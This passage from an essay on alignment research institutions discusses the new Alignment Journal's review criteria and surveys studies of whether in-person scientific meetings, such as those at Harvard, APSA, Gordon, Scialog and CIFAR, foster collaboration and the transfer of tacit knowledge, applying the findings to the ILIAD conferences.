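The *Proceedings* let authors publish the same paper elsewhere, before or after. The journal doesn't allow this, except for preprints and substantially extended versions of earlier conference papers. The restriction makes it look more like an established academic journal, but authors now risk more by giving their best work to an unknown journal.

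The Alignment Journal has also published three criteria for accepting papers. A paper must be correct, it must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim has to matter even without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, so a theorem would qualify, and so would "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea. Getting more of these would help address the complaint that academics can't abandon failed approaches.

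The criterion of value still leaves much to reviewers' taste. In an earlier forum discussion, *Review AI alignment posts*, one researcher usually found comments on the details of a piece of work more useful than arguments over whether it was worth doing. Another suggested reviewing the two separately. When John Wentworth criticised the field in 2024, ILIAD's participants disagreed about which work is worth doing, and a written criterion won't make them agree. AI may help more with judging correctness than value. The Alignment Journal plans to give reviewers AI-written reports only after they have filed their own, so that the AI doesn't sway their first judgement.

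People also still disagree about how far to accommodate academic expectations. One commenter on the Alignment Journal's first announcement argued that most key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy. Riedel replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal, but he saw no point in starting one that excluded the work that matters. The published scope includes moral philosophy, but the editors will reject research agendas and position essays without review unless they make a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Another commenter thought the announcement read as if written for LessWrong, so other academics might not feel it was meant for them. The editors answered that this was how they tended to talk and promised to use more conventional language.

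In October 2026 the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review. Together they needed nine reviewers and had three. The editors have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if researchers in the field find the journal useful.

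## What studies of other sciences show about meeting in person

Studies of meetings in medicine, political science and biology come fairly close to showing what would have happened if the participants had stayed home, which nobody can test for an ILIAD conference. These studies mostly count joint papers and grant applications, so their results are evidence about collaboration. The evidence on tacit standards comes largely from case studies, and the evidence on founding a field comes from history.

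### Ninety minutes in one room

The best-designed experiment took place at Harvard Medical School early in 2012. Harvard was offering grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of imaging technology, and every application had to include someone who had attended one of three evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned the 402 participants to twelve rooms of 28 to 43 people. Half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

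Applications were due five weeks later. Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28 per cent applied together, which is 75 per cent more than the 0.16 per cent among pairs who had come on the same evening but sat in different rooms. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about eleven would have done so anyway, so the effect amounts to about eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a margin of error from 4 to 112 per cent, and in their simplest analysis the effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

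After the events, every participant received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details. People from different rooms could therefore read the same ideas, but people who had shared a room still applied together more often. Talking seems to have added something to reading, which makes the experiment especially useful for judging a field whose members read each other online.

The effect came mainly from pairs in the same clinical area, such as neurology. Sharing a room raised their chance of applying together from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent, but had no detectable effect on other pairs. Past co-authorship predicted a joint application about a hundred times as strongly as sharing a room did. Reviewers did not score same-room applications any higher, and nobody tracked whether the applications led to publications.

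### The conference that a hurricane stopped

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme of about 3,000 papers was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify who would have attended.

The study calculated what share of participants in each year from 2009 to 2012 went on to write a paper with someone else on the programme. It did the same for the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, which was held every year, because a general fall in collaboration among political scientists after 2012 should have lowered the figures for both meetings. Across 17,467 academics, the cancellation reduced a participant's chance of writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about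 16 per cent. The reduction appeared among people from different institutions. In the full sample, it was largest among those working on the same theme, whose chance of writing together roughly halved.

But the same people published about as many papers in total as they would have otherwise. They wrote slightly fewer with people from the cancelled meeting and slightly more with others. Neither change is statistically clear, but together they suggest that the conference mostly affected who worked with whom. The partners people missed may have been better than the ones they found. When two participants in the cancelled meeting published together, their paper appeared on average in a journal ranked five places lower on a list of about 150.

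The programme doesn't show which co-authors of a paper planned to travel, so the sample includes people who would have stayed at home, and this probably makes the estimate too low. The storm also stopped the job interviews held alongside the conference. Campos and colleagues looked for signs that this explained their result and found little. Their evidence still comes from a single cancellation of a very large convention. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin used the same storm to study 29,142 articles, and estimated that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

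### Smaller meetings

The Gordon Research Conferences look more like ILIAD. Each brings 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week, with one programme of talks and free afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, followed 1,254 attendees of fifteen Gordon conferences in biology held between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two biologists who had similar interests, experience and publication records but did not attend.

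Matching can't remove the selection effect entirely, because people who are looking for collaborators have more reason to go. Chai and Freeman therefore predicted attendance from how far away people lived, how long they had been publishing and how closely they resembled the typical attendee, and used this prediction in place of actual attendance. With this method, collaboration with other attendees rose by 9.4 per cent for people who had never worked with anyone else there, and by 19.5 per cent for people who had. Total collaboration did not change significantly, so here too the meeting seems to have affected whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated.

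The method is sound only if distance, experience and resemblance affect these collaborations solely by influencing who attends the conference. This is doubtful for experience, since a biologist thirty years into a career has a different choice of partners from a beginner. The estimated effect also depends heavily on the method. For people with no earlier ties, the estimate without the correction is a more than tenfold increase, and the corrected effect disappears when everyone is pooled together. The study is better evidence that such meetings help some people find partners than of how much they help. Among attendees, junior researchers were 64 per cent more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other participants.

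Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American funder, runs Scialog meetings, where about fifty early-career scientists spend three days together and write joint grant proposals before they leave. In *The Science of Scialog* (2022), the funder says it aims to rapidly form teams of people who have never worked together. Organisers use software to assign everyone to discussions of about ten people and to groups of three or four. In *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues studied 254 participants at four of these meetings and found that pairs who wrote a proposal together had spent 63 per cent more time in conversation than pairs who did not, after adjusting for group size.

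For one of the meetings, Zajdela and colleagues could also test whether the conversations had caused the partnerships. The software had produced many almost equally good timetables, and the organisers had picked one. The researchers reconstructed 2,500 alternatives. If talking made no difference, the eventual partners should have had about as much time together under the alternatives as under the real timetable. The real timetable gave them more time together in over 99 per cent of comparisons. Strangers who shared a small group were 8.7 times as likely to write a proposal together as strangers who did not.

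This is far larger than the Harvard effect, but the two are hard to compare. People get to know each other better by talking in a group of four for half an hour than by walking round a room with forty others. Scialog participants also had to find partners before going home if they wanted the money, so most would have written a proposal with somebody anyway, and the groups determined with whom. Time spent together had no significant effect on whether a proposal won funding, and the study did not track whether the teams went on to publish.

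Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, returned to the same meetings to study teams of three. They compared the 52 such teams with nearly 114,000 other possible trios. Half an hour together as a trio was associated with 22 times the odds of forming a team. When all three pairs had met, but never as a trio, an equivalent amount of conversation was associated with about 13 times the odds. When only one pair had met, the odds were 2.4 times as high. Zajdela and Landry caution that this analysis is not causal evidence, but it suggests that organisers who want larger teams should try to have every pair meet, even if the whole team never meets together.

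It is less clear whether scientists need to be in the same building. Northwestern Engineering's *Are Conferences Worth the Time and Money?* (2022), an account of the Scialog research, reported that assigned sessions helped as much at virtual meetings as at in-person ones. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024) compared five virtual and four in-person meetings, with over 12,000 pairs of scientists. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) put more weight on meeting in person, mainly for building a community. An online meeting with assigned small groups may therefore introduce people almost as well but do less to make them feel part of a field.

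### Four decades of meetings without a common employer

After 2024, agent foundations researchers wanted colleagues they could work with for years, so a single meeting is a poor model of what they needed. The strongest recent study of a longer arrangement is about the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR pays for researchers to meet, often for decades, and gives them small grants for joint work, but it mostly does not employ them.

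Buehler, Daley and Demes (2024), in *Assessing the impacts of convening experts*, studied a programme on gravity and cosmology that began in the mid-1980s. They matched its 93 members with 93 similar scientists, chosen from more than 26,000 people who had written papers with members. By 2022 the members had a much denser network of joint papers than the comparison group, and other scientists cited their work more.

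The comparison is weak evidence. The 93 controls were never a group, so nobody would expect them to write with one another as often as people who attend the same meetings. Several thousand papers in the data have more than a thousand authors, and being listed together on one of these is little evidence that two people ever worked together. Most of the people CIFAR picked were well established, some founders had collaborated before, and several early members moved to Canadian universities. Buehler and colleagues also matched people on output over their whole careers, which the programme may itself have changed. The study does show that a group can keep working together for more than thirty years with meetings as its main common institution, if its members have secure jobs elsewhere.

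A shared task may help as much as the meetings do. *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (2025) compares 101 researchers who jointly developed a guideline with a matched group who did not. New collaborations were about equally common in both groups before 2015, and then rose sharply among the developers. The developers had a document to finish, as MIRI's participants did in December 2013.

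### What laser builders couldn't learn from papers

The classic evidence for tacit knowledge in science comes from Harry Collins, a British sociologist. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had built and described in print. He found no laboratory that got one working from written sources alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff, though groups with such contact did not always succeed. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

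One detail missing from the papers was the length of the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's electrode. The wire had to be short, but a circuit diagram shows only that two parts are connected, and at first nobody realised that the length mattered. Groups that copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without knowing why.

Collins later studied a measurement on sapphire, a possible mirror material for gravitational-wave detectors. The best mirrors lose very little energy when they vibrate. Physicists measure this with the quality factor Q, which is higher when less energy is lost in each cycle. The vibration's amplitude falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after Q/π cycles, which takes nearly an hour if Q is 300 million and the crystal vibrates 30,000 times a second.

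A Moscow group reported values of this order around 1980, but Western laboratories could not match them for almost twenty years. A Glasgow group did so in 1999, after members of the two groups had visited each other and worked side by side. The method involved hanging the crystal from a thread, and success depended on details such as the material of the thread and how lightly one greased it. The visits also taught the Glasgow physicists how long to keep trying before deciding that a piece of sapphire was bad. Seeing how carefully the Russians worked gave them reason to trust the result before they could reproduce it.

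These visits lasted days or weeks, so people can pass on a particular skill in person without sharing an employer. But the visitors were already experts, and both sides knew which skill they were after. Collins thought that authors could reduce the problem by adding a few details to their papers, such as how difficult a measurement had been. The studies describe a few difficult cases in depth and don't measure how often scientists manage well with written instructions alone.

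In a more recent study of gravitational-wave physicists, *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* (2023), Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes distinguished exchanging information from being socialised into a scientific community. One physicist they quoted described settling in an hour at a blackboard what might have taken weeks by email. Another described arranging a new collaboration in ten minutes, because it was immediately clear in person who was really interested. Social Science Space's *Do Conferences Still Matter?* (2023) goes further and argues that the crucial value of conferences lies in the trust that maintains a scientific culture.

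### From lasers to definitions

Collins's result about laser building mostly does not carry over to theorems, because a proof contains, at least in principle, everything a reader needs to check it. Duclaux and colleagues could formalise the cooperation argument in Lean without visiting MIRI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* took the grain-of-truth problem from published papers.

It applies better to judging how long to persist. A mathematician who has worked on a definition for three months without success has to decide whether the definition is bad or merely difficult, as the Glasgow physicists had to decide about their sapphire. Mathematicians rarely report in a paper how many definitions they tried first. They can tell a colleague over lunch, and might also say so in a blog post, as alignment researchers do more often than most academics.

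A group that misunderstands what it was taught about building a laser soon finds out, because the laser doesn't work, but someone who has learned a senior researcher's taste in definitions has no such check. Close contact could pass on a mistaken standard as effectively as a good one, and the pupils would agree with their teacher in either case. This objection matters most in alignment theory, where few results are tested in practice.

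The closest statistical evidence concerns scientists who meet on panels to judge grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* uses differences in when reviewers served to estimate the effect of serving together. Pairs who had met this way cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of meetings. But scientists can cite a colleague without adopting any of that colleague's standards.

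Daily contact seems to have a further benefit for people who are still learning. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Engineers in the same building as their whole team received 22 per cent more written comments on their work than engineers with distant teammates, and the difference largely vanished when the offices closed in 2020. Sitting together also reduced how much programming they did. Emanuel and colleagues describe this as a choice between training for later and output now. Resolution prefers people who need little mentorship, so it has mostly chosen output.

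### Did conferences and journals found cybernetics?

The *Proceedings of ILIAD* justifies its plan for a journal partly by citing the histories of game theory and cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, held ten early meetings on the subject between 1946 and 1953. Warren McCulloch, who studied the brain, chaired a core group of about twenty, and a few guests joined each meeting. The members included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson.

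The same people came back year after year, so they had time to argue at length. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had started by treating the brain as if it were a digital computer and had slipped into saying that it was one. Others argued about whether a theory of information could ignore meaning, as Claude Shannon's did. Several members thought psychoanalysis was hardly a science, although the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie was one of the group. They did not settle these questions, but scientists from very different subjects came to share a vocabulary of feedback and information. Participants in the Berkeley boundaries workshop could not do the same for their own terms in four days.

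The public record is incomplete because the foundation published edited transcripts of the last five meetings but not of the first five. The group founded no journal. Two journals later appeared on another continent. *Cybernetica* began in Belgium in 1958, at least twelve years after the first conference, and *Kybernetik* began in Germany in 1961.

Wiener had fallen out with McCulloch by the last meetings, and neither Wiener nor von Neumann still took part. After 1953 most members carried on in their own disciplines. Their ideas spread into control engineering, computing, psychology and family therapy, but few universities set up departments of cybernetics. This can be seen as a failure to found a field or as a great success in changing several others.

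The part of cybernetics that alignment theorists still use most directly is the good regulator theorem, which W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 with his former student Roger Conant. Ashby had been a guest at the 1952 conference. Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the transcripts, opened a laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and Ashby joined it in 1961. The conferences had helped bring the two men together, but the theorem came from people with years of salaried work at a university. The laboratory closed in the mid-1970s, soon after its military funding ended.

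Game theory fits the editors' account even less well. It grew out of a 1944 book by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Over the next fifteen years, much of the mathematics came from people paid to work on it at Princeton and at RAND, a research organisation in California. Princeton also published four volumes of collected papers. The *International Journal of Game Theory* did not appear until 1971. Conferences and publications surely helped both subjects, but neither history shows that a conference followed by a journal is enough to establish a field. Two successful examples could not show this without failed fields for comparison.

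### A few hundred people who already read each other

The Harvard booklet is a reason to think that meetings still matter to people who follow the same forums. Other parts of the evidence apply less easily to alignment. Harvard and Scialog both offered money for joint proposals within days or weeks, so they measured the combined effect of a conversation and an incentive to act on it. ILIAD is not known to have attached grants to new partnerships, and Lakin dropped a plan to do so for the boundaries workshops. Without the money, similar conversations might not lead to joint work.

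Most participants at Harvard were also strangers to one another, whereas theoretical alignment is such a small field that many people at a conference have met before. Chai and Freeman's figure of 19.5 per cent for people with earlier ties may be more relevant to them. It is consistent with the Pittsburgh conversation between Demski and Garrabrant, but it comes from the doubtful method described above.

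A small field might also gain more when a meeting introduces suitable co-authors. A political scientist who misses one conference can find another co-author among thousands, which is probably why total output hardly changed in 2012. Someone who needs a specialist in infra-Bayesianism has perhaps a dozen people to choose from, so a collaboration that begins at a meeting may not displace one with somebody else. This argument is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies tested a field this small.

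Travel costs probably matter in any field. Catalini, Fonsrosen and Gaul, in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, found that collaborations increased by 0.3 to 1.1 times after a low-cost airline opened a route. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) reports that easier entry to China increased collaboration less where conferences had already brought researchers together, which suggests that conferences can partly replace other visits. Both results are reasons for a conference to pay for independent researchers' flights, which the 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon did not do.

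The field is too small for some experiments. Suppose ILIAD's organisers chose among applicants by lottery, and attending raised the share who later co-author a paper with another participant from 13 to 15.4 per cent, as large an effect as in political science. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, they would need more than 3,000 people in each group, many times the size of the field. A lottery among a few dozen borderline applicants could detect only a very large effect.

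Assigning people to meet at random within a conference is much more practical. If 150 people spent ten half-hour sessions in random groups of four, and nobody met the same person twice, there would be 2,250 assigned pairs and 8,925 others. If 2 per cent of the assigned pairs worked together over the next two years and 1 per cent of the others did, the assigned pairs would include 45 partnerships instead of the 22 or 23 expected by chance, a difference unlikely to be luck. The experiment would take five hours of a five-day meeting and leave the rest of the timetable to the participants. It would show whether conversations at ILIAD cause new partnerships, which no alignment conference has yet measured, but not whether ILIAD increases the total amount of good research.
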